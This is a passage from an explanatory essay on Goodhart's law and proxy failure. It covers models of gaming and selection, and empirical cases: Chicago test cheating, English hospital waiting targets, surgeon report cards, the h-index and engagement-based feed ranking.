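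Hard selection can backfire even when a measure's errors average zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets harder. The error distributions differ only in having heavier tails where the goal is worse. Even light-tailed errors can remove the benefit of hard selection if they depend on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all very high scores then belong to these candidates, so very hard selection yields an average true value of at most 1.

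Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin. The theorems show that the outcome depends on the tails and on how error is related to the goal, which differ from one measure to another, so they do not establish harm as the default. The claim about timing is stronger, at least for someone who sees only the scores, because M keeps rising whether V rises or falls. Finding the turning point requires measuring V independently among the highest scorers, who are few by definition. In the example with slips, checking ten colleges would be enough.

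## What changes when the people measured respond

A student who picks the highest-scoring college from a list may pick one whose score is high partly by luck, but that choice does not change the colleges. A college that knows how students choose can raise its score without becoming a better college. The error in the score then depends on how much a high score is worth to the college, so acting on an accurate measure can make it inaccurate.

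### Real effort and gaming

Suppose that each extra point of score is worth w to a college, so that w stands for the stakes. The college can add e points through real improvement, such as better teaching, at a cost of ae²/2. It can also add g points through gaming, such as chasing $5 gifts from graduates, at a cost of bg²/2. The squares mean that each further point costs more than the last, because the college takes the easy steps first. It chooses e and g to maximise

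w(e + g) − ae²/2 − bg²/2.

The next point of real improvement costs ae, so the college stops when ae equals w, which gives e = w/a. In the same way, g = w/b. The real share of the gain is

e / (e + g) = b / (a + b).

Half of the gain in score reflects better quality if gaming costs as much as improvement, but only 20 per cent does if gaming costs a quarter as much. With a = 4, b = 1 and w = 8, for example, the score rises by 10 points and quality by 2, and four-fifths of what the college spends to raise its score goes on gaming.

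The real share does not depend on w. Doubling w doubles both the improvement and the gaming, so in this model a stronger reward always improves teaching, though by much less than it raises the scores.

### When some can game more cheaply than others

If a and b are the same for every college, gaming adds w/b to every score. This changes neither the order nor the z-scores, just as an equal pay raise wouldn't.

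Colleges usually differ in how readily they game a ranking, because one has a large data office and another has a president who refuses to do it. Suppose college A starts with a quality of 60 and college B with 50. Each one-unit increase in the stakes raises the quality of both by 1 point, but gaming adds a further 1 point to A's score and 6 to B's.

| Stakes (w) | Quality of A | Score of A | Quality of B | Score of B |
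|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 61 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | 52 | 64 |
| 3 | 63 | 66 | 53 | 71 |

At stakes of 3, both colleges teach better than they did at the start, but a student who trusts the score now chooses the worse one.

Across many colleges, call 1/b a college's gaming ability, and suppose that it is unrelated to quality. The correlation between score and quality is then

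1 / √(1 + w²k²),

where k is the standard deviation of gaming ability divided by that of quality. If k is 1, the correlation is 0.89 at stakes of 0.5, 0.71 at stakes of 1 and 0.24 at stakes of 4. If k is zero, the correlation stays at 1 whatever the stakes. An even race therefore turns into a loss of information as soon as gaming ability varies, and the loss grows with the stakes.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) derives this result for a much wider range of rewards and costs. In its model, each person has a natural action, what they would do if nobody were watching, and a gaming ability. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. New users of a measure can therefore make it less informative for existing users. If employers and donors start to read a ranking that only applicants used to read, a high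 place becomes worth more, colleges try harder to game it, and applicants learn less from the ranking.

A measure can still reveal quality when some people can raise it more easily than others. In the economist Michael Spence's signalling theory, people of higher quality find it easier to raise the signal, so they raise it further and still rank higher. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) contrasts this with a case in which a high score may come from either quality or skill at gaming, and the reader cannot tell which. In 2020 slides on the paper, Frankel and Kartik point out that higher stakes make scores more informative for a reader who values gaming ability itself. For example, a college hiring a manager to improve its rank would learn more from high-stakes scores than from low-stakes ones.

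Frankel and Kartik say their model is deliberately simplified and their point is qualitative. To apply the formula to a real ranking, a researcher would need to know how much colleges differ in their ability to game it, which is much harder to observe than their scores.

### Work that nobody measures

In the two-effort model, quality never falls because gaming takes nothing away from teaching. In practice, gaming and teaching may take up the same hours. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

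In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, an hour of work is equally burdensome to the teacher whatever the task. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing, the teacher does best to spend every hour on the first. A fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when the employer could measure the first task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not, and the reasoning also applies to teachers. It holds only if people will do some work without a bonus and the unmeasured task is essential.

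Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and to divide them as the school asks. Let the value of the week be the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on everything else. If the school asks for an even split, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works 45 hours, all on basic skills. Effort and test scores both rise, but the value of the week falls to 45 × 0 = 0.

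Most cases are less extreme, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for them. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best reward for an hour spent on them is the value of that hour minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. If an extra hour on basic skills is worth $10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth $16 an hour, the best reward is $10 − $8 = $2. If the other teaching is worth $24 an hour, the best reward is −$2, so the school would do better not to reward test scores at all. The two kinds of teaching may instead support each other, for example if children who read fluently are easier to teach to write. The effect on other teaching is then added rather than subtracted, so the school should reward basic skills by more than they are worth on their own.

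Holmstrom and Milgrom offer indirect evidence. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent agents, who work for commission. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory that firms avoid strong rewards where important work goes unmeasured, but neither shows that employees would neglect that work if they were paid differently.

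Employees can also misdirect their effort when a job has only one task and the employer measures it. Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise a model by the economist George Baker in which a proxy responds to work at the wrong times. Suppose an hour of work in spring adds 3 points to the goal and 1 to the score, while an hour in autumn adds 1 to the goal and 3 to the score. The proxy looks fair over the year, since an hour in each season adds 4 points to both. But an employee who earns w for each point of score will work three times as long in autumn as in spring, even though an autumn hour adds only a third as much to the goal.

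If working t hours in a season costs t²/2, the employee works w hours in spring and 3w in autumn. The goal rises by 6w at a cost of 5w², counting both in the same units. The net gain is 1 at w = 1, peaks at 1.8 when w = 0.6, and turns negative above w = 1.2. A perfect measure would have given a net gain of 5. The employer does best with a weak reward, as Baker concluded, even though nobody in this example cheats or makes an error.

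### Unread books

Computer scientists came to the problem through their work on automated decisions. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school admitted children on this basis, parents would soon buy books they didn't read to get their children in.

"Strategic Classification" models admission as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can alter an application at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains from any change that secures a place and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to judge applicants as they were before any changes.

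Suppose that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that a book costs 0.04 on this scale. Parents will buy up to about 50 books. If the school sets the bar at 100, it will admit children from every home that started with more than 50 books. If it sets the bar at 150, it will admit only those whose homes started with more than 100, and it will make no mistakes. But a family that started with 120 books must buy 30 more to get its child in, even though the child was already one the school wanted.

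This works because every family pays the same price. The problem of unequal gaming ability returns if some families can get books at half price. They will buy up to 100, so those that start with just over 50 will clear the higher bar. If the school cannot tell which families these are, no bar will sort everyone correctly.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible rule when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on the applicant's start and end points, as it does with books. For general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is similarly hard to find local optima, rules that no small adjustment would improve. These hardness results concern the worst case, and ordinary problems may be easier.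 When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimate of their costs was rough.

Organisations often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that publishing a rule can even help if better candidates find it easier than others to improve the features that cause good performance, because publishing makes candidates compete harder on those features.

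### Predictions that change what they predict

An unread book does not affect how well a child does at school, but a bank's forecast can affect whether a borrower repays. A customer whom the bank considers risky pays a higher interest rate and may default for that reason. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions of this kind, with strategic classification as a special case. They need to know only how far the data shift when the model changes, so they do not model what people want or how much effort or money gaming takes.

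Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, which can be retold with borrowers. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would repay if forecasts had no influence. The bank sets its terms by the forecast, and they shift each group's repayment rate from that baseline by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50 per cent, upwards if the forecast is above 50 and downwards if it is below. If the bank forecasts 70 per cent for the better group, 74 per cent repay. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent repay. With further retraining, the forecast and the repayment rate both settle at 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it.

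The model with the lowest average squared error differs from the stable one. It forecasts repayment rates of about 83 per cent for the better group and 17 per cent for the worse one. Actual repayment is then about 77 and 23 per cent, so both forecasts are wrong, but the total error is still smaller than the stable model's because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Accuracy is itself a proxy here, and a bank that cared only about maximising it would harm some borrowers by pushing the worse group further into default.

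Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the function that scores its errors is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, drivers might all take a road when a forecast shows it clear and all avoid it when the forecast shows a jam. Each forecast would then be wrong, and a new one based on the latest traffic would be wrong in the other direction.

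Frankel and Kartik's model can behave in either way. Suppose a college admits students partly on a score, relies on it with strength r, and re-estimates r each year from the previous year's applicants. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the new r is 1/(1 + k²r²), where k again compares the spread of gaming ability with that of quality. With k = 1, r goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and converges to about 0.68. With k = 3, r ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13, because applicants game the score when the college relies on it heavily, the college then relies on it much less, applicants game it less, and the score looks reliable again.

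Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between a stable model and the best one, but the limit can be large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that retraining may reach different stable models depending on where it starts. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, which is false when people learn new ways to game a measure, as Sauder found at law schools.

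### Is the failure of proxies universal?

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people began breeding rats. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that the same thing can happen in any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect proxy, even when nobody intends to cheat.

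Their argument applies only when something rewards or selects on the proxy and there are many ways to raise the proxy that do not depend on the goal. The search for a higher proxy will then tend to find the easiest ways, regardless of their effect on the goal. One of their examples is addiction. They say the brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is, and that a drug can raise the signal directly, so the habit of taking it grows stronger while the person's health gets worse.

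John and colleagues claim only that proxies are under pressure to fail, and they list things that can limit it. A proxy may have a direct causal link to the goal, one that nobody can fake. Whoever uses the proxy may face competition, so that a firm with useless performance targets loses business. And proxies can inflate without becoming less informative, as when every college games the rankings equally.

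These qualifications make the claim more plausible but harder to test. If a proxy fails, one can say the pressure was strong, and if it survives, one can say something held the pressure back. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the pressure and the constraints before seeing the result. John and colleagues say that nobody has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to failure.

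The journal published about twenty commentaries with the article. One accepted that a single phenomenon lies behind the examples and applied the idea to the science of animal welfare. Another pointed out that people's everyday rules of thumb also rely on proxies but do not fail through feedback, perhaps because the successful ones involve no conflict of aims. A third argued that two of the biological examples, runaway sexual selection and the race of newborn marsupials to reach a teat, are not failures, and put more emphasis on the resources needed to produce a signal. This fits the models above, in which the difficulty of gaming a measure determines how much of a rise is real.

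Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, thought the article did not go far enough. Watve described academics who pursue different proxies and make each other's worse, and outsiders who profit from the proxies that academics chase. Another commentary noted that organisations often adopted metrics because they considered personal judgement unjust. A corrupted metric may still be fairer than the judgement it replaced, so evidence that a proxy has become worse is not by itself a reason to abandon it.

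### What to check before setting a target

The models suggest several things that someone could find out before attaching rewards to a measure.

| Condition | What to find out | The danger is greater if |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What one more point is worth to those measured | the reward is large, or new audiences start to use the score |
| Relative cost of gaming | The cheapest way to gain a point with and without real improvement | gaming is much cheaper |
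| Inequality of that cost | How much money, skill and scruples vary | they vary widely and have little to do with quality |
| Unmeasured work | What else the same people do with the same hours | that work is essential and competes for time |
| Source of the data | Who counts, and who can check | those measured report their own figures |
| Speed of correction | How long it takes to notice gaming and change the measure | people find new methods faster than that |

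If gaming is easy, the score will rise much faster than performance on the actual goal. If gaming is easier for some people than for others, the score will also rank people wrongly, and high stakes make this worse. Performance on the goal falls only when people neglect unmeasured work or when the gaming itself does harm.

The last two rows are based more on cases such as Columbia and Temple than on any theorem. Self-reported data make gaming easier, since it is easier to change a figure than to change a college. Fast correction usually helps, but if users re-estimate a score too eagerly, it can swing back and forth, as it does with k = 3.

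Some responses to a measure are easy to predict. Anyone could have worked out from the 2001 formula that collecting $5 gifts would raise a college's alumni giving rate far more cheaply than making more graduates grateful for their education. Colleges also differed in how hard their fund-raising offices worked, for reasons that had little to do with teaching. So even before any college asked for small gifts, one could have predicted that the giving rate would probably become a worse guide to graduates' satisfaction.

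## Targets in schools, hospitals and research

Few people check whether a college that rises in the rankings also teaches better. Schools and hospitals are easier to check, because researchers can give a class a second test or count how many patients die. A few studies have measured both the target and the goal. They found that some targets failed outright, but others did much of what governments wanted.

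### Changed answers in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was progressing. A new head of the school system then attached penalties to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could lose its entire staff if it did not improve. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

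Some teachers and administrators cheated, for example by correcting pupils' answers before handing in the tests. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of cheating in Chicago pupils' answers to individual questions between 1993 and 2000. One sign is a jump in a class's scores followed by little growth, or even a fall, the next year, because the pupils had not learned as much as their scores suggested. Another is a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

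Strange answers can occur by chance, and so can a jump in scores followed by a slump. In most classes the two had little to do with each other, but the jump and slump became sharply more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that it happened in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed many cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, it detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated cases in which a good teacher had achieved the same gains honestly.

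In 2002 the school system let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much pupils had gained since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
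| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

On the official test, the suspected classes gained more than the classes that seemed to have good teachers, but on the retest they gained much less. Ranking Chicago's teachers by the official gains would have put these two groups in the wrong order.

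Cheating had little effect on the city's average, because few classes cheated in any one subject. If 2 per cent of classes each gained 16 false points in reading, the city's average gain would be about 0.3 points too high. But cheating did make the scores a poor guide to particular classes.

Cheating also depended on the stakes. After 1996, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, which were at little risk from the new rules. In a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given subject by about 0.4 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by 0.65. These effects are large compared with the overall rate of 1.1 per cent, especially since the threat was mild. No elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years. Cheating took more trouble in classes that combined two grades, because they took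 two different tests, and these classes were 65 per cent less likely to cheat.

Retesting pupils with the same kind of test can expose altered answers, but not drilling. To detect drilling, a researcher must check whether scores also rise on a different test of the same subject that has no stakes. This comparison can understate real learning, because pupils may not try on a test that doesn't count. Jacob and Levitt cite an earlier study by Jacob as evidence both that accountability can raise achievement and that schools neglected untested material, so real learning and gaming may have occurred together. Other researchers they cite found that schools tried to feed pupils more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period.

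### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers can also raise a pass rate by choosing which pupils to help. Suppose the pass mark is 60, three pupils are on course for 30, 55 and 80, and a teacher can spare ten hours of extra help. If each hour adds one point to a pupil's score, only helping the pupil on 55 can raise the pass rate, and the school would get no credit if either of the others gained ten points.

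Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago after the 1996 reform and again after No Child Left Behind, a federal law that judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the achievement range made noticeable gains in reading and maths, while the weakest made none. The evidence of gains was mixed for the strongest pupils.

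Neal and Schanzenbach infer from this that the level of the pass mark determines which pupils get a teacher's time. They observed test scores and did not measure how teachers spent their time. But in slides on the study they quote a press report in which school staff say they had to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass anyway, and concentrate on the rest.

The pass rate overstated how widely pupils had improved. This is a milder failure than cheating, because the pupils in the middle may have learned more, although their gains came on the high-stakes test and could partly reflect drill. The weakest pupils did not benefit from the reform, but the study did not find that they got worse.

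### Waiting for an operation in England

In 2000 the British government promised to cut the longest wait for a planned operation in England in yearly steps, from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and those who did well got more freedom to run their hospitals.

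Reported waits fell sharply. In March 2003 almost no patients on England's waiting list had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, where governments did not use the same threats. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, give these figures but doubt that they can be taken at face value, since much of the data came from the hospitals and nobody audited it systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three.

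One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years. The case does not show how common such harm was. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

Better evidence came from *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), which used individual patients' hospital records to compare waits in England and Scotland before and after the English targets. Relative to Scotland, England's average wait fell by 13 days and its 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. Hospitals often took patients off the official list for a time by recording them as unfit or unavailable, so those days did not count towards the official wait. This could not have produced the result, because the patient records count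 every day from the decision to admit someone until the admission.

Most of the difference arose because waits in Scotland got longer. The estimates imply that, after allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and fell by less than a day in England. The targets therefore seem mainly to have prevented an increase, assuming English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which makes the assumption more plausible. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same team, found that long waits fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed between the two. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where hospitals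 that missed their targets faced different consequences. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also showed shorter waits in England.

They also measured gaming. English hospitals were under more pressure when a larger share of their patients would miss the target unless they had their operations within three months. For each percentage point by which that share rose, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed about 14 more from the list without admitting them, and suspended about 8 more. Removals and suspensions therefore made up roughly one-third of the extra movement off the list. Some of this may have been legitimate, since waiting lists include people who have died or had their operation elsewhere.

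Nothing suggests that other patients' care got worse. Emergency admissions did not fall, hospitals did not send planned patients home sooner, and the death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7 per cent. The death rate after heart attacks fell more, by 2.1 points. Heart attack patients do not join waiting lists, so something other than the targets probably explains much of that fall, and it could have hidden some harm from the targets. But within England, hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not have higher death rates. The study could not follow patients whom hospitals removed from the list and never treated.

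In this case the measure did not collapse in any of the three senses. Hospitals gamed the target, and the official figures probably looked somewhat better than the truth, but patients did wait less than they otherwise would have. One reason may be that the proxy was so close to the goal, since the target measured waits and patients wanted shorter ones.

### Four hours in the emergency department

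Shorter waits are less obviously the goal in an emergency department, where patients mainly want to survive. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer, or treat and discharge 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95 per cent in late 2010.

Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals met the four-hour limit by bringing in extra staff or cancelling operations while the government was measuring waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of letting them in. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Faulty memory is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, though, so waits had probably improved.

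The ambulance service had a similar target, to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If response times were recorded accurately, the number of responses in each successive interval should fall fairly smoothly around the limit. At some ambulance trusts, it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped immediately after. Inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

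A spike like this can also help show what a target achieved. All English hospitals had the four-hour limit, so none could serve as a comparison group, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead used the spike in departures just before four hours. They estimated the smooth curve that waiting times would have followed without a target. If the curve predicts that 100 patients will leave in the last few minutes before the limit and 250 do, about 150 would otherwise have stayed longer. They used the same method to estimate the expected numbers of tests, admissions and deaths, and compared these with the actual numbers.

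They estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, and reduced their chance of dying within 30 days by 14 per cent. A year after the visit the reduction was 3 per cent, partly because more patients had died from any cause by then.

Part of the improvement in waiting times was still artificial, so a hospital could game the target and save lives at the same time. Doctors admitted more people to the hospital to end their recorded wait. These extra patients used hardly any resources on the wards, which suggests that many of the admissions were just placeholders. The admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5 per cent.

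The result depends on the assumption that staff did not choose which patients to hurry. If they mainly hurried those who were likely to survive anyway, the death rate just before four hours would look low even if speed made no difference. Gruber and colleagues found little difference between hurried patients and others in the characteristics that hospitals record, but doctors can notice things about a patient that are not in those records.

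The reason fewer patients died is also uncertain. The target's effect on waits varied with the severity of patients' conditions, while its effect on admissions varied little. The fall in deaths varied in the same way as the effect on waits. When wards were crowded, the target's effect on admissions changed, but its effect on waits stayed about the same and the fall in deaths did not change. This suggests that faster care, rather than extra admissions, explains the fall in deaths. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers call the evidence strong but not causal. A later study of more than 5 million English patients also supports this explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

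### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990 New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added the rates of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began to publish both in late 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look incompetent.

Early studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. But these studies counted only patients who had the operation, and surgeons have some choice about whom they operate on. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. A surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the state's records show, so no adjustment can completely remove the temptation to choose healthier patients.

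A surgeon's published death rate can improve while more patients die. In an invented example, a surgeon sees 100 patients whose records look alike. For 80 of them, the operation carries a 1 per cent risk of death. The other 20 are frail, with a 10 per cent risk of death if they have the operation and a 20 per cent risk if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 2.8 patients die, and the published rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns the frail patients away, the published rate falls to 1 per cent, but about 4.8 of the 100 patients die.

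Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this trap by studying everyone who might have needed the operation. They followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Because heart attacks are emergencies, hospitals had little control over who entered this group. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

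The report cards shifted surgery toward healthier people. Bypass patients in the two states had spent about 4 to 5 per cent less time in hospital in the year before their operation than expected from the trend elsewhere, while heart attack patients as a whole had become no healthier. Heart attack patients were also slightly more likely to have a bypass, but only if they had not been in hospital the year before.

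Patients who had been in hospital did worse. Their chance of returning with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and they were also more likely to have another heart attack. The effect on their death rate is less clear, since it rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. The heart failure results held when the comparison was limited to nearby states. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

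This is the clearest case here of a target that harmed the goal. The published rates were not useless, since severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were worse off overall, at least in the first few years. (Their data end in 1994, too early to show whether weak hospitals eventually improved.)

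Publishing surgical deaths made patients sicker, while a crude limit on emergency department waiting seems to have saved lives, probably because surgeons could choose which patients the measure counted. A surgeon who declined a frail patient removed a likely death from the published figures. Emergency departments could make patients wait in an ambulance, but they could hardly turn them away.

### The h-index

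Universities and funders use citations as a proxy for research quality, often through the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The h-index affects who gets hired, promoted and funded.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested how well the h-index reflects a scientist's standing. They collected the publications of 4,000 highly cited researchers in biology, computer science, economics and physics, and compared each year's ranking by h-index with a ranking by awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of scientists in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36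 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields and two databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

In physics, the h-index stopped distinguishing the most honoured scientists from the rest of this elite group. Awards are also only a proxy for good research, so the result does not show whether research got better or worse.

The timing fits Goodhart's law, because the link broke after universities began to use the index. But the highly cited physicists' average number of co-authors per paper also rose, from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Large experiments list every member on every paper, so thousands of people can have a high h-index from the same well-cited papers. They would probably do this even without the index, since building a particle detector takes thousands of people.

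Giant collaborations cannot be the whole explanation, because Koltun and Hafner found that the index also became much less informative among scientists who averaged 100 co-authors or fewer. Smaller teams had been growing as well, and some of that growth may be gaming. Suppose two scientists have each written ten papers with 15 citations per paper, which gives both an h-index of 10. If they add each other's names to all their papers, each has 20 papers and an h-index of 15, without any new research. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned in 1981, long before the h-index, that giving every author full credit would encourage this, and he proposed dividing the credit among them.

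Koltun and Hafner tested a version of the h-index that divides a paper's citations by its number of authors. With this version, the scores of the two scientists in the example would fall from 10 to 7 if they shared their papers. Its average agreement with awards rose slightly, from 0.28 in 1989 to 0.32 in 2019, while that of the ordinary index fell.

This does not settle whether gaming caused the decline. Hardly anyone was hired for a high divided score, so scientists had no reason to inflate it, and Goodhart's law would predict that it held up well. But it would also have held up if teams had grown only because science had become more complicated. Goodhart had a similar comparison in the 1970s, between the money measure the Bank of England had chosen and the one it hadn't. The h-index worsened more than other citation measures, as his law would predict, but total citations and several measures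 that universities rely on less also became poorer guides. A shared cause, such as longer author lists, therefore probably explains much of the decline.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing fields or countries that adopted the h-index for hiring at different times. If author lists grew faster wherever jobs began to depend on the index, that would be evidence of gaming. Koltun and Hafner's data show that the measure failed and that authorship played a large part, but they don't show why scientists added names to their papers.

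## Engagement measures on online platforms

Social media platforms judge posts by how people respond to them, much as universities judge scientists by their citations. Citations build up over years, but a platform scores posts every time someone opens the app, and users can see within hours which of their posts worked. Gaming the measure can therefore spread much faster than in universities.

### How a feed is ranked

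Platform companies mostly want people to keep coming back. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that their leaders would give up a lot of likes and comments to gain daily users. But the number of daily users doesn't help a platform decide which post to show someone next. Platforms therefore use a proxy, engagement, which means actions such as liking a post, replying to it or watching a video to the end. Users instead want to see posts that are worth their time, and platforms often have to use engagement as a proxy for that too.

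When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, its software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions, mostly of how likely this person is to take a particular action. The software multiplies each prediction p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X shows the posts with the highest scores, after some adjustments such as marking down repeated posts by the same author. The weights it published in August 2026 included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the moderators, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. The table applies these three weights to invented probabilities.

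| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.075 |
| Political insult | 4% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.147 |
| Insult that more people would report | 4% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.053 |

A ranking model can place an insult above a photo because it predicts that the insult will start an argument. Some users concluded from the model's weights that one report cancels 468 likes, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, points out that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not their counts. People report posts so rarely that the weight on reports has to be large to make any difference.

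A ranking algorithm that uses engagement to pick a few dozen posts out of thousands tends to pick posts whose engagement overstates their value, just as a student who picks the top-scoring college tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Facebook analysis that is consistent with this. Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often.

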